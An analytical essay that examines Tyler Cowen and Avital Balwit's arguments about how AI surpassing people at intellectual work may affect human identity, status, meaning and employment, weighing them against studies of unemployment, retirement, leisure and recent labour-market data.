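# Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit on human identity and status once AI outthinks people

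## The essay and what it claims

"AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?" is an essay of about 4,000 words by the economist Tyler Cowen and Avital Balwit, chief of staff to the CEO of the AI company Anthropic. The Free Press, an online publication, ran it on 12 May 2025. Cowen and Balwit expect AI to surpass people at intellectual work and to bring great benefits by doing so. They also foresee an identity crisis among people who have valued themselves for their intelligence.

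Cowen and Balwit ask how AI could harm people's sense of identity and status even where nobody loses a job, while much public argument about AI and work concerns jobs and wages. Both held secure positions when they wrote the essay, and both describe unease about how much their abilities would still be worth.

In *Today at 4 p.m.*, Bari Weiss (2025), founder and editor of The Free Press, called the essay "the most important essay we've ever run" on AI and gave its subject as "the most profound identity crisis humanity has ever faced". The line under her headline was more optimistic, promising an age of unprecedented flourishing. That afternoon, 13 May, she hosted a livestream with both authors. The 45-minute recording, The Free Press's *How to Prepare for the AI Takeover*, is open only to paying subscribers. According to Weiss, the three discussed whether people are helping to build the tools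 of their own obsolescence, what the change will mean for human flourishing, and how to adapt practically once machines are far more intelligent than people. Writers on AI safety often use "takeover" to mean AI systems seizing power, but none of the topics Weiss listed concerns that.

The account below of the essay's argument is based on the two passages Cowen reprinted on his blog, three questions another writer quoted from the essay, and The Free Press's descriptions of it, not on the full text.

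### The authors and their interests

Cowen holds the Holbert L. Harris Chair of Economics at George Mason University and is chairman and faculty director of the Mercatus Center, a research centre there, according to the Mercatus Center's *Tyler Cowen* page. He writes the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok. He is also a Free Press columnist and continues to write about AI. *AI is about to expose you* (Cowen, 2026) introduced a new column on the subject on 1 December 2026.

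Balwit works for Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. The company makes Claude, the AI model she writes about in the essay. Fore (2026), in *Dario Amodei has only 1 direct report, his chief of staff*, reported in June that Amodei manages one person and that every other senior leader answers to his sister Daniela, the company's president. A profile of Daniela Amodei by Everything-PR names Balwit as her brother's one direct report. At the time of Fore's report, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $965 billion.

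Balwit wrote in a personal capacity. Cowen announced the essay in the Marginal Revolution post *How will AI change what it means to be human?*, where he told readers what her job was and added that her views do not reflect those of her company, Anthropic. She still earns her living at a firm that sells the product the essay discusses.

Cowen has a looser tie to Anthropic. On 28 April 2025, two weeks before the essay came out, the company announced an Economic Advisory Council that included him. The council advises Anthropic on AI's effects on labour markets, growth and wider social and economic systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Forms Council to Explore AI's Economic Implications*. It also helps to steer research for the Anthropic Economic Index, which Enterprise AI World's *The Anthropic Economic Advisory Council Offers Expertise Regarding AI's Impact* describes as an effort to track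 AI's effects on work and the economy. Cowen linked to the announcement in Marginal Revolution's *Tuesday assorted links* (2025) and wrote that he was "happy to be a member". His later post on the essay mentions Balwit's position but not his own.

These interests give readers more reason to doubt some of Cowen and Balwit's claims than others. An AI company gains when readers believe its models will soon write better than professionals, so readers have some reason to discount that forecast when it comes from inside the company. An employee's admission that the product makes her feel less valuable is unlikely to help sell it, so it deserves more trust. Some doubt remains even there, because a warning about how powerful a technology is can also advertise it.

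### Identity, status and meaning

Identity here is what a person takes to make them who they are and to give them worth in their own eyes. Status is the standing and respect they have in the eyes of others. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always. A tax lawyer's identity is in trouble if she privately suspects that a program could do most of her work, even if her clients still defer to her. Meaning is a person's sense that what they do matters. Someone who leaves a prestigious firm to look after a dying parent may find more meaning but have less status.

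Fortune (2026) later reported, in May 2026, that Cowen thinks losing status hurts people more than losing income. It quoted him as saying that "those who lose suffer more psychologically than those who gain". If he is right, a reshuffle in which every fall in rank is matched by a rise still leaves people unhappier on balance, even if nobody's pay changes.

In the essay, the people with the most at stake do knowledge work, which is paid work that consists mainly of reading, analysing, deciding and writing. The technology at issue is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Cowen prefers the term "strong AI" and sees a continuum with no sharp threshold. "Superintelligent", which he and Balwit also use in the essay, is a stronger term for machines that exceed people. By Balwit's account, the Claude of May 2025 had not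 reached that point even in her own trade, because she could still write better than it did.

### The argument and its two witnesses

Cowen and Balwit's guiding questions are what it means to be human beside superintelligent machines, what exactly is special about human minds, and "What is there left for our species to do?" Lee Rainie, who directs a research centre on the digital future, quoted them in a short reply, *The mixed impact AI systems will have on the essence of being human* (Rainie, 2025). The order of the questions matters because many educated people would answer the second with some form of "intelligence". If they also believe that machines will have more of it, they have no obvious answer to the third.

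Flourishing and crisis can have the same cause. When a machine does intellectual work quickly and cheaply, everyone who needs the work done benefits, but the people who used to supply it lose whatever they gained from being hard to replace. Most knowledge workers belong to both groups. Balwit does too, and she writes that she is both impressed and humbled when she gives Claude a task at work.

Balwit introduces herself with the line "I was Claude pre-Claude." She could write memos, strategy documents and talking points at 2,000 words an hour. She now calls that skill obsolete because the models are far faster than she is. She thinks they are not yet as good, but she expects them to match her soon and then surpass her.

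Balwit's skill can be obsolete even while she writes better than a model, probably because her colleagues valued getting decent prose very quickly. Someone who needed talking points by noon went to her because other good writers would have taken until evening. Once a model can produce a passable draft immediately, her only remaining advantage is quality, and many memos don't need the extra quality.

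Her complaint is also comparative. She writes that Claude easily does what used to make her feel "uniquely valuable". She writes at least as well as before, but many more people can now get a fast, competent memo whenever they want one, and a sense of worth that depends on being rare cannot survive that change. Her standing with others shows no sign of having suffered. A year later she was still the only direct report of the head of a company worth nearly a trillion dollars. Her case is a loss of identity with no visible loss of status, so the two words need separate definitions.

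Balwit's second example is about her partner, whose brilliance she calls "a huge reason we are together". When she has a hard question, she now sometimes wonders whether to ask her partner or the model, and sometimes she picks the model. She finds this "eerie and uncomfortable". She does not write that she thinks any less of her partner, but she now relies on the model for a small part of what her partner did for her, and being good at answering hard questions was part of the attraction. Retraining or a basic income might help with problems in the labour market, but neither would help with this one.

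Cowen, by contrast, was 63 and had tenure at a state university, and he writes that he is not personally worried about his future. Even so, he asks himself every day how to stay relevant and how to avoid living off "the slow decay of a system that cannot last". His case comes close to a controlled comparison, because tenure removes the fear for income and the worry is still there. He worries about both status and meaning, or whether other people will still have a use for what he does and whether it will still matter. He gives no argument in the passage for his forecast that the system cannot last.

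He is also amazed at how few people ponder such questions. He singles out the excuse that AI "hallucinates", meaning that it produces false statements and presents them as fact, and calls this "the fool's trap of 2025". He seems to have in mind someone who catches a model in an error and concludes that it is useless, without asking how often it is right or how often a human expert would be wrong. That person then treats a present fault as permanent and stops preparing for anything else. The jibe is fair against someone who reasons like that, but it does not answer the more careful objection that in some work a rare but confident error does more harm than the speed does good.

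### Three separate claims

The essay makes at least three separate predictions: that AI will exceed human ability, that this will damage people's sense of their own worth, and that people can adapt. A reader could accept any one of them and reject the rest, and some have better support than others.

For the first claim, Balwit draws on her own experience as someone who uses the model at work and knows her craft well. By May 2025 she had observed that the model was faster. She predicted that its work would also be better, but gave no date beyond "soon" and proposed no test. Her examples are drafting documents and answering hard questions, which make up a good deal of knowledge work but fall well short of the whole of human intellect. Cowen's remark about hallucination removes one bad reason for doubting the forecast but adds no reason for believing it.

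The second claim has the most direct support, since Cowen and Balwit both report the effect in themselves. Their reports show that it can happen, but not how common it will be, because both belong to the group most likely to feel it, people who rose by being quick and articulate and built part of their self-regard on that. Weiss's wording is also stronger than theirs. Balwit feels "conflicted", and Cowen puts a question to himself each day. To predict the worst identity crisis in human history, one has to make two assumptions that don't follow from their reports: that the feeling will grow much stronger as the models improve, and that it will spread to people who never thought of themselves as especially clever.

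Balwit's case shows that the second claim can come true before the first. She felt the loss while she was still the better writer, so the harm can come before superintelligence, or even AGI, if a good enough model is at hand. Conversely, a person who never staked their worth on outperforming the alternatives could watch a machine overtake them and feel little loss. An unstated premise links the two claims, namely that people's self-worth depends on being better than whatever else is available. A critic of the essay would do best to start with that premise.

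The third claim has the least support. Weiss promised readers an account of how "we can all survive the coming maelstrom", and adaptation was on the agenda for the livestream. But in the personal passages, neither author reports having adapted. Balwit writes that she feels conflicted every time she uses Claude for a task at work, and Cowen still asks his question daily.

Adapting could also mean two different things. One is staying useful by learning the tools and finding work that the models do badly. Cowen's question about relevance concerns this kind of adapting, and if the first claim is right, the question gets harder to answer every year. The other is no longer basing one's worth on intellectual superiority. That would address the crisis directly, but it requires people to change what they admire in themselves and each other, which a course in using AI won't teach them to do.

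Cowen's writing of December 2026 hints at what such a change might look like. He argues that the way people use AI reveals their character. Some hand in its output without checking it, and he infers that they only ever wanted to pass. Others ask it about the history of the place they are walking through. He harshly criticizes a man who secretly records his dates and has AI suggest improvements to his banter. On this view, curiosity earns the respect that knowledge used to earn. That might console a curious person whom the models have surpassed, but it still ranks people, and those at the bottom will mind.

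Balwit and Cowen have both argued the point at greater length elsewhere, Balwit in a 2024 essay on whether people can be happy without jobs, and Cowen in a 2026 talk, where he expected meaning to be plentiful and intellectuals to lose status.

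## Balwit's case that people can be happy without jobs

In the Free Press essay, Balwit described how it felt to watch AI catch up with her. A year earlier, in *My last three years of work*, she had asked whether people could be happy once AI did nearly all the work, and her answer was hopeful (Balwit, 2024). The magazine Palladium published that essay on 17 May 2024 and later changed the "three" in its title to "five".

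Balwit, then 25, opened her essay with "These next three years might be the last few years that I work." Fortune (2024) based a news story on that sentence and counted her among executives "predicting their demise". Most of the essay, though, is about the psychology of life without a job.

### The forecast

Balwit expects AI to overtake people first in work done online. "Essentially anything that a remote worker can do, AI will do better," she writes, and she names copywriting, tax preparation and customer service as early cases. She expects this because models have improved predictably with better algorithms, more data and more computing power. They improve in jumps because each new one takes months to train, so an apparent plateau may only mean that the next model isn't finished. She also compares AI with the person who would otherwise do the task, not with the best person alive. A model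 doesn't need to be able to write a prize-winning novel to replace a copywriter, since most copywriters can't write one.

She makes three exceptions. Electricians, plumbers, gardeners and hairdressers will keep their jobs for longer because robotics lags behind. Regulation will keep some people in medicine and the civil service, though fewer over time. In some jobs, customers will want a person even if a machine is as good or better, because they value the relationship. She lists counsellors, doulas, carers for the elderly, babysitters, preschool teachers, priests and sex workers. She thinks the remaining jobs might even pay enough to keep about as many people in work as today.

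The claim about remote work can be checked against the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in an October 2025 paper of the same name. It measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, a standard close to Balwit's. The best agent at launch did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

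A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months supports her view of the direction and speed of change. It doesn't yet support her claim about "anything", because the best model still falls short on more than half of the projects, and she predicted that AI would do better than people, not just as well. Her three-year deadline is May 2027, which leaves little time to close the gap. The later title allows five years, until May 2029, which looks much safer. Even a perfect score would show only what AI can do, and employers may take years to act on it. The 2026 evidence on whether young people are already losing jobs to AI is mixed.

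### Replacing the income

Balwit then assumes that everyone's financial needs are met, which she admits "may feel like cheating". The usual proposal for achieving this is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Because everyone receives it, it marks nobody out as a failure, and it doesn't stop when the recipient finds a job, as unemployment benefit normally does. Balwit leaves aside who would pay for it and notes that no government had adopted an answer as official policy.

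The assumption lets her separate the harms of unemployment. People who lose their jobs usually lose money, feel ashamed, and have empty days to fill. If the first two cause most of the misery, people could be happy in a world with a basic income and hardly any jobs.

Her main evidence that unemployment does cause harm comes from Spain. People in poor health are more likely to lose their jobs and slower to find new ones, so researchers have to rule out this reverse explanation. In *Feeling Useless*, Farre, Fasani and Mueller (2018) did so by studying the collapse of the Spanish construction industry. The industry lost more than 60% of its jobs by 2013, while national unemployment rose from about 8% to more than 25%. Some regions had relied on construction much more than others before the crash, and the economists used this difference to predict how many jobs each region would lose for reasons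 unrelated to health. They then looked at national health surveys. When the collapse raised unemployment by 10 percentage points, the shares of the affected population reporting poor health and mental disorders each rose by 3 points.

Balwit says that people who lose their jobs become about 15% more likely to report poorer health and about a third more likely to report a mental disorder. These figures appear to be the same 3-percentage-point increases, expressed relative to starting levels of about 20% for poor health and 9% for mental disorders. If so, her wording understates the harm, because the figures are averages over a population in which only one extra person in ten was out of work. That comes to about three more people with a mental disorder for every ten more without a job, although some of the three may have been relatives of the unemployed or workers who feared losing their own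 jobs.

It is harder to tell how much of this harm comes from lost money. Farre and colleagues note that earlier researchers have consistently found that financial strain predicts distress among the unemployed. They also cite a Danish study that found no effect of unemployment on health, and its author suggests that generous benefits may make a difference. Both points support Balwit's case. But the economists also list losses that a basic income would not replace: relationships at work, self-esteem, a sense of control, and a daily structure.

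### Shame

Balwit's hope depends heavily on the idea that unemployment hurts less when nobody can take it as a personal failing. Her best example is the first spring of the COVID-19 pandemic, when Canadian employers temporarily laid off about a million people. Schieman, Mai and colleagues (2022), in *A Forced Vacation?*, surveyed national samples of workers in September 2019 and March 2020, then questioned the same people again in April and May. They measured distress by asking how often people had felt anxious, nervous, restless, sad or hopeless. Their April analysis covered 3,169 people, including 309 who were temporarily laid off. After adjusting for earlier distress and for differences in background and work, they found that those laid off were slightly less distressed in April than those still working, but the difference had disappeared by May.

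The April difference was only 0.08 points, and circumstances were unusually favorable for those laid off. Four in five of them thought it at least somewhat likely that they would get their jobs back. The government paid people the pandemic had put out of work, and those laid off reported no more financial strain than anyone else. The people they were compared with were either risking infection at work or adjusting to working from home. Balwit acknowledges that distress rose later and that long spells without work may differ from short ones.

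She also cites a study by Jennie Brand, Becca Levy and William Gallo of several hundred older American workers who had been laid off individually or had lost their jobs when a whole plant closed. Balwit reports that depression rose in both groups. Among men it was worse after a layoff, as one would expect if being singled out causes shame, but among women it was worse after a closure. She concedes that the researchers had no good explanation for the women's result, yet she still concludes that shame plays a role, which the study supports only for men.

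Spain fits her argument less well. Unemployment there reached about twice the 13% that Canada recorded in April 2020, and builders could not reasonably blame themselves for the housing crash. Yet Farre and colleagues found stress, hopelessness and feelings of uselessness. If sharing a misfortune with many others were enough, Spanish builders should have coped better. The economists attribute their distress to the very low chance of finding another job. A worker displaced by AI who receives a basic income would have money, like the Canadians, but no job to go back to, like the Spaniards. None of the job-loss studies Balwit cites tests that combination.

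Her own forecast creates a further problem, because shame disappears only if nearly everyone stops working, and she expects jobs to be lost unevenly. A tax preparer could be out of work for a decade while the plumber next door is busier than ever. On her more optimistic view of wages, employment stays near today's level, so anyone without a job still stands out. A long period of partial job loss could therefore be worse than either full employment or no employment at all.

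Balwit's best answer is that people compare themselves mainly with their peers. If AI displaces most tax preparers at about the same time, each of them will know many others who lost their jobs, and everyone will know the cause. That should reduce the shame, but the builders in Spain also knew many others who had lost their jobs, and everyone knew the cause there too.

### Empty time

Retirement does combine an income with permanent absence from work, and it carries little shame. The studies Balwit found had conflicting results. After retiring, men in urban China were happier and English men reported better mental health. Researchers followed about 15,000 French people from seven years before retirement to seven years after. They found less fatigue and fewer depressive symptoms after retirement, but no change in the risk of major chronic diseases. But Dhaval Dave and two colleagues, using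 American data from 1992 to 2005, found that retirement worsened mental health by 6–9% and increased difficulties with mobility and daily activities by 5–16%. They attributed the harm partly to less exercise and less company. The harm was smaller among people who were married, stayed active or kept working part-time.

Retirement is also an imperfect guide for the young, because people respect a retired headteacher for her past career, and someone whose profession disappears when he is 25 has no such record. Balwit's other comparisons have similar gaps. Students enjoy their summers, but they go back to their studies in the autumn. She thinks the landed gentry of earlier centuries were "fine" with their hunting, letters and balls, though she admits there is little data on how they felt. She also cites survey evidence that American women became less happy between the 1970s and the 2000s, while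 more of them took jobs, and she rightly adds that leaving work might not reverse the decline.

A paper by Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner and Hal Hershfield is more useful. It found that wellbeing rises with free time up to a point and then falls. The fall depended on what people did with the time. Participants said they could have too much time alone or unproductive time, but no amount of social or productive time seemed excessive. Balwit considers part of the evidence less reliable because it came from asking people to imagine having more time. If the finding holds, people without jobs could be happy provided they spend their days exercising, seeing friends and playing with their children.

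Not everyone agrees that they would do so. *What Will We Do?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that does not mention Balwit, argues that free time alone does not lead people to worthwhile activity. More than half of American adults do something artistic, but only 2% centre their lives on it. The share who had read a book for pleasure in the past year fell from 61% in 1992 to 48.5% in 2022. According to the essay, people who already read will read more if they have more time, but others will not start, because such habits form in childhood. The writer runs an organisation that teaches through Socratic dialogue, so has a stake in the remedy, and concedes that nobody knows how to find enough good teachers for billions of displaced workers.

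Balwit can reply that she never asked everyone to become an artist. She still dances ballet because moving that way gives her joy, though she knows she will never be a leading ballerina. Many people paint or sing a little without centring their lives on it, and they are already doing what she recommends. Seeing friends requires even less training. She also suspects that the worry partly reflects a class prejudice that only the rich can be trusted with leisure.

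Aaron MacLean (2025), in *Not Letting AI Master Us*, doubts that most people use the time AI saves them as well as Cowen does. He quotes Cowen, who says he is "busy reading some Trollope and also thinking about my next Free Press column". The quotation probably comes from Cowen's *Does AI Make Us Stupid?* (2025), a 23 June column about a research paper on writers who use ChatGPT. MacLean contrasts Cowen with the many people who watch short videos on public transport. He worries more about students who let AI write for them, because he thinks people who stop writing stop learning to think.

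Some people already have the extra time. Cowen told the interviewer Joel Hellermark that a memo that once took four hours might now take ten minutes with Claude, and that workers take the saved time as leisure. MacLean offers no figures for how they spend it, and watching videos on a commute is weak evidence of what the same person would do with a free year. Balwit has somewhat better evidence in the Canadian interviews, in which many workers said they valued the time for their families and for looking after themselves. But those workers were in lockdown, with little else to do. If MacLean is right about people's habits, the free-time study counts against Balwit's case, since watching videos alone is solitary and unproductive.

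### Losing a life built around work

Even someone with enough money, no shame and plenty of good ways to spend the day might miss the work itself. Lucas Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, gives a philosophical account of why. He disputes the common argument that people who lose their jobs can find meaning elsewhere, in family, sport, hobbies or civic life, though he is not replying to Balwit. He grants that those sources exist and that some may be better than a job, but denies that people who built their lives around work can simply switch to them.

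Scripter argues first that in a country where a job is the normal way to contribute and earn respect, losing it damages a person's standing and self-image, however good the alternatives are. Second, he holds that meaning comes from commitments and projects that people build up over many years, and that nobody can create new ones by an act of will. A long-haul trucker, for example, may think of life on the road as part of who he is. If self-driving trucks take over within a few years, he loses both his job and the occupation in which he might have found another. Music might be an excellent source of meaning for somebody else, but he has neither the training nor the interest. Scripter suspects a basic income may be necessary, but it would not restore what the trucker has lost. He also draws on the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who thinks people might reasonably grieve for work even in a better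 world.

Scripter doesn't estimate how many people would suffer in this way or for how long, and he accepts that some would adapt easily. He also limits his argument to the transition and the people who grew up before it, allowing that the harm may not arise once nobody has worked for a long time. He and Balwit can both be right, because she describes a society that has already stopped expecting people to work.

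Balwit has a stronger answer than patience, which is that the people concerned already have much of what she recommends. She counsels her friends and family because it matters that she is the one doing it, even though a trained therapist would do it better. The trucker may already be a father and a friend, with commitments outside work as old and deep as those he has lost. Scripter's argument is most troubling for people who let such ties weaken for their careers, likely including ambitious knowledge workers.

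### Being needed

Near the end of the essay, Balwit discusses the Culture, the society in Iain Banks's science-fiction novels. Its citizens have all the goods, space and energy they could reasonably want. Banks gives them one desire that the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself, "the urge not to feel useless". They satisfy it through good works, seeking out less advanced civilisations and intervening in their history.

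The example points to a harm that the division into money, shame and time leaves out, though a novel is not evidence. The Culture's citizens suffer none of those three harms and still want to be of use. Farre and colleagues similarly found feelings of uselessness among Spaniards who had lost their jobs. Balwit recognizes the difficulty and takes it further by asking whether people would still turn to the stars if machines could do that better too.

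Balwit replies in part that people can do things for joy, for a relationship or to improve themselves, without being the best at them. An AI researcher told her he was practising for the future by taking up surfing and jiu-jitsu, which he is not particularly good at. The advice is sensible but hard to follow. In 2024 she wrote that others write better than she does and that she doesn't care, "at least not all the time". Her unease about Claude a year later suggests she still cared a good deal.

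She also expects AI itself to help. If intelligence can find a cure for purposelessness, machines capable of replacing people should be able to find it. She admits this may sound "self-serving or wishful". A very capable AI might well be good at suggesting activities, introducing people to one another or treating depression. But it could not make a person's work necessary if it could do that work better. Friends and children often need a particular person, so Balwit's case is strongest for people who are needed in this way.

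## Cowen's case that meaning will be plentiful but intellectuals will lose status

Cowen predicted the decline of his own class more than a year before he wrote with Balwit. In a January 2024 Bloomberg column, which he excerpted in the Marginal Revolution post *What are the actual dangers of advanced AI?* (2024), he wrote that AI might limit the status and earnings of the "wordcel" class, internet slang for people who make their living from words and symbols. He expected good writing to become less valuable within five years because AI can improve almost anyone's text. Knowing several languages, another mark of an educated person, would also count for less. He thought AI might reverse the high status that the West has for centuries given to "ideas people", who are good at developing and expressing new ways of thinking.

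Besides those predictions about status and money, Cowen (2026) made one about meaning in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*. Speaking at Google DeepMind in London on 8 July, to an audience that included many philosophers, he said he expects "a surfeit of meaning for quite a long time". He rejected the idea that people will soon have nothing to do but play the flute or pet a sheep.

### More meaning than people can handle

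Cowen thinks strong AI will force people to rebuild every institution, which he calls the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. His first example is the lobbies, charities and think tanks around Washington. He had seen one of them, the Institute for Progress, advertise for one person to do a whole think tank's work using AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

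Cowen doesn't assume that people will rebuild well. He points to Buffalo, New York, which had gorgeous buildings before 1940 but then got parking structures and ugly banks, even though it was in one of the richest countries. But he expects the high stakes to leave people "drenched in meaning", to the point of exhaustion. New AI models used to excite him, but now they arrive so often that he looks at his calendar and wishes the companies would wait a week.

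Cowen is too quick to conclude that people will find meaning because the stakes are high. A task can be hugely important without giving most people an important part in it. Whoever replaces the think tank may find plenty of meaning in the work, while the researchers who used to staff one have no part in it. Cowen's evidence comes from his own life and from people who build AI, and neither is much of a guide to the experience of a county clerk whose office somebody else is redesigning.

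The new jobs Cowen predicts partly address this. He thinks collecting data for AI could become the largest sector after health care, and he expects rapid growth in running experiments and in helping other countries adopt AI on their own terms. Anyone who helped Kenya use AI to save thousands of lives would have good reason to think the work mattered. But sorting data or serving as a test subject, which he calls "humans as guinea pigs", might provide a wage but little sense of importance.

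### Leisure comes last

Richer people can afford more leisure, but when work pays more, they also give up more income for each hour off. Cowen expects the second effect to dominate for years. He thinks an 18-year-old who learns to use AI now will get ahead of everyone who waits, even in horse training. He expects the "leisure dividend" to come much later. John Maynard Keynes predicted in the 1930s that the grandchildren of his generation would work 15 hours a week. Those grandchildren kept working hard and took much of their extra leisure as longer retirements, and Cowen expects AI to exaggerate the pattern. At 64, he doubts he will see his own share unless AI greatly extends his life.

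Cowen gave Hellermark a different account in Sana's interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once*. He said workers take the time AI saves them as leisure, and called the total gain in leisure and fun "pretty large today". Both accounts could be true of different people. A salaried employee who finishes a memo early has little reason to tell the boss, while someone building a company puts the spare hours into more work. If so, the surfeit of meaning goes mainly to ambitious people, and many others get the free time first.

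### Rule-followers and "AI maniacs"

Cowen calls the people most absorbed in AI "AI maniacs" and means it as praise. One is a 15-year-old from Long Island who asked him for help getting a grant for a company that works with AI agents. The boy's grades were so bad that he hadn't thought about college, yet Cowen rates his chances as reasonably high.

Cowen contrasts the boy with the people who "follow the rules". They come from good families, attend Oxford or Cambridge, work long hours to become partners in law or consulting, and can earn well over a million pounds a year. He suggests that over 20 to 25 years, "say two-thirds of them are toast". The figure is a supposition with no model or data behind it. He jokes that an American in this group will end up as a mid-level manager at a Houston energy company, earning $300,000 a year instead of $1.5 million. That person would still be rich by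 most people's standards, but Cowen expects the loss of rank to feel horrible.

On a February podcast from the Hoover Institution (2026), Cowen worried about how these people would vote. They have great political influence, and he said he didn't know "how we survive that politically".

In *Three More Thoughts on AI*, Bruenig (2026) gives a historical reason to take the reversal seriously. Strength and speed were worth more before machines took over much physical labour, and intelligence now earns the highest pay. A later technology might make neither physical ability nor intelligence matter much. Bruenig thinks people have mistaken a quirk of current technology for proof that the clever deserve what they earn. If he is right, a change in what the market rewards would also discredit that belief.

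### Fewer intellectuals and more charisma

AI already knows more than any scholar, so Cowen expects the return to being an intellectual to fall. He thinks he and the Stanford professor Rob Reich, who was listening, are safe because people already care what they think, but he expects far fewer successors. Those who break through will matter more, as philosophers did in the nineteenth century, when there were few of them. Companies, religious bodies, wealthy patrons and spouses will support them as universities lose status. He would like the world to want more people like himself but admits this may be a "greedy, selfish little intuition". He also expects clergy to lose some authority, since believers can ask a model what a passage of scripture means.

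Ordinary staffing decisions could close the path into intellectual work. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) says he thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with a staff of about 35 when he ran it. He had earlier told a journalist that he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose today's AI over 20 junior and senior staff, and many friends and former colleagues objected. Furman treats whether AI should replace these people as a separate and more important question, because they learn by doing the work. An office could cut its junior staff without losing any output this year, but have nobody to promote in fifteen years.

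Cowen extends his forecast to ideas in his own discipline. In the last chapter of a monograph published in March 2026, he asks what will replace marginalism, the reasoning about small changes on which modern economics rests. A critic responded in the New Savanna blog post *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), describing him in the full title as waiting for the machines to take over.

Cowen expects being present in person to become more valuable. Since GPT-4 came out, he has made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances as before, and he writes fewer books. Looks and dress will count for more, though charisma matters more than beauty, as Napoleon showed. He denies that this future will be shallow. People today have far more control over their hair, teeth and clothes than anyone in medieval Oxford had, and few of them feel shallower for it. He guesses that 85% of people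 would welcome spending less time over books.

That may be right about most people, but it is hard on those who are shy and awkward. Scholarship has given them a way to earn respect, and charisma is harder to acquire by studying.

### Why a known human keeps their value

Cowen expects AI to beat people easily at proofs and logic problems, but he still thinks it matters that Hegel, Kant and Adam Smith were human. When Taylor Swift sings about love, her audience hears a woman who has been in love and has just got married. A machine can't offer that, even if its song is equally good. He therefore expects philosophers and musicians to put as much of themselves into their work as they can. His model is Susan Sontag, whom people read for her philosophical thinking even though a philosophy department might not have hired her.

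This is a preference for human work, meaning that buyers or audiences want a person to have done something even where a machine does it as well or better. It depends on the audience knowing who did the work. Cowen told Hellermark, in the Sana interview, that people don't want an AI podcast but that with writing "they don't know". He thinks readers will come to accept AI prose, and that within about a year a model will write a newspaper column at least as well as he does. So the preference protects a live talk by a famous economist much better than a good book by an unknown writer. Newcomers are also in trouble because they have to become known before anyone cares that the work is theirs.

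Cowen gives examples of the preference but doesn't estimate how much people will pay for it. Russ Roberts, who interviewed him for the Hoover Institution podcast, argued that companies hire consultants largely to talk to human beings about their organisation. Cowen agreed but said the firms could provide that with perhaps a third of their current staff.

### Whether he has changed his mind

The 2025 essay warned of an identity crisis, and a year later Cowen was predicting too much meaning. Separating meaning from status removes most of the contradiction. A partner who loses her rank and spends five frantic years rebuilding a law firm around AI could have less status but more meaning than ever. Cowen still expects distress, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, quotes him as predicting that people will feel "disoriented and sometimes demoralized".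 The reporter, not Cowen, uses the phrase "identity crisis" in that article.

One remaining difference is that Balwit described losing something in her own eyes while her career flourished, which neither status nor meaning captures. Cowen's talk contains little that addresses this loss beyond the advice to stay busy. The other difference is how many people the crisis affects. The essay was about what would be left for the species, but by 2026 Cowen thought life would feel "more normal, maybe happier" for most Americans. He had limited the crisis to professionals and intellectuals, which is easier to believe.

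### Comparative advantage and wages

Cowen denies that AI will bring mass unemployment. When Hellermark asked why companies would still need back-office staff, he said regulation was part of the reason but "most of it is just comparative advantage". Comparative advantage is the principle that a less productive worker still gains by doing the task in which their disadvantage is smallest.

Suppose an hour of AI computing yields 100 reports or 20 lessons, and an hour of human work yields one of either. If the person spends an hour teaching a lesson the AI would otherwise have taught, that frees three minutes of computing, enough for five reports. If the person spends the hour writing instead, they produce only one report. The person should therefore teach, even though the AI teaches twenty times as fast.

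If computing costs $2 an hour, an AI lesson costs 10 cents, and nobody will pay a person more than that for a lesson that is no better. The person has a role but earns at most 10 cents an hour. If computing cost $400 an hour, the person could earn up to $20 an hour, which could be a living wage. Computing would stay that expensive only if it were scarce and other valuable uses competed for it.

A writer at Econlib uses the same scarcity to explain human work, and cites a 2025 model by the economist Restrepo in which wages converge on the cost of the computing needed to replicate a worker's skills. The economics blogger Noah Smith, whose earlier post on the subject drew heavy criticism, clarified in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that he thought such jobs were possible, not certain. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a post on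 the forum LessWrong, objects that comparative advantage doesn't determine wages, the number of jobs, or who receives the gains.

The preference for human work can raise the ceiling. A parent who will pay $30 for a human teacher doesn't see the 10-cent lesson as the same product. But most of the examples Cowen gave Hellermark were jobs like installing solar panels and running laboratory experiments, which AI can't do without a capable body. These examples illustrate a shortage of good robots more than comparative advantage, and the jobs would protect workers for as long as the shortage lasts.

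Cowen also argued on the Hoover Institution podcast that producing more goods generates the income to buy them. That holds for the economy as a whole, but most of the income could go to whoever owns the machines. Outside the Beltway's *A Bullish View of AI That’s Not So Bullish* quotes The Economist's worry that sufficiently cheap and capable AI could leave people with no income except from capital.

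### Young workers in 2026

So far the employment data fit Cowen's denial of mass unemployment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, analysed American payroll records up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide displacement. But employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their peers in less exposed work. It fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while their peers' employment grew by about 10%. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

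The detail supports part of Cowen's account of who loses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, the sort people learn from courses and textbooks, but grew among experienced workers in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Students who mastered the curriculum and expected a job for it are the young version of Cowen's rule-followers. There is no sign yet of a decline among his well-paid partners. The researchers found little effect on base pay, although that measure leaves out bonuses and equity, which make up much of top earners' pay.

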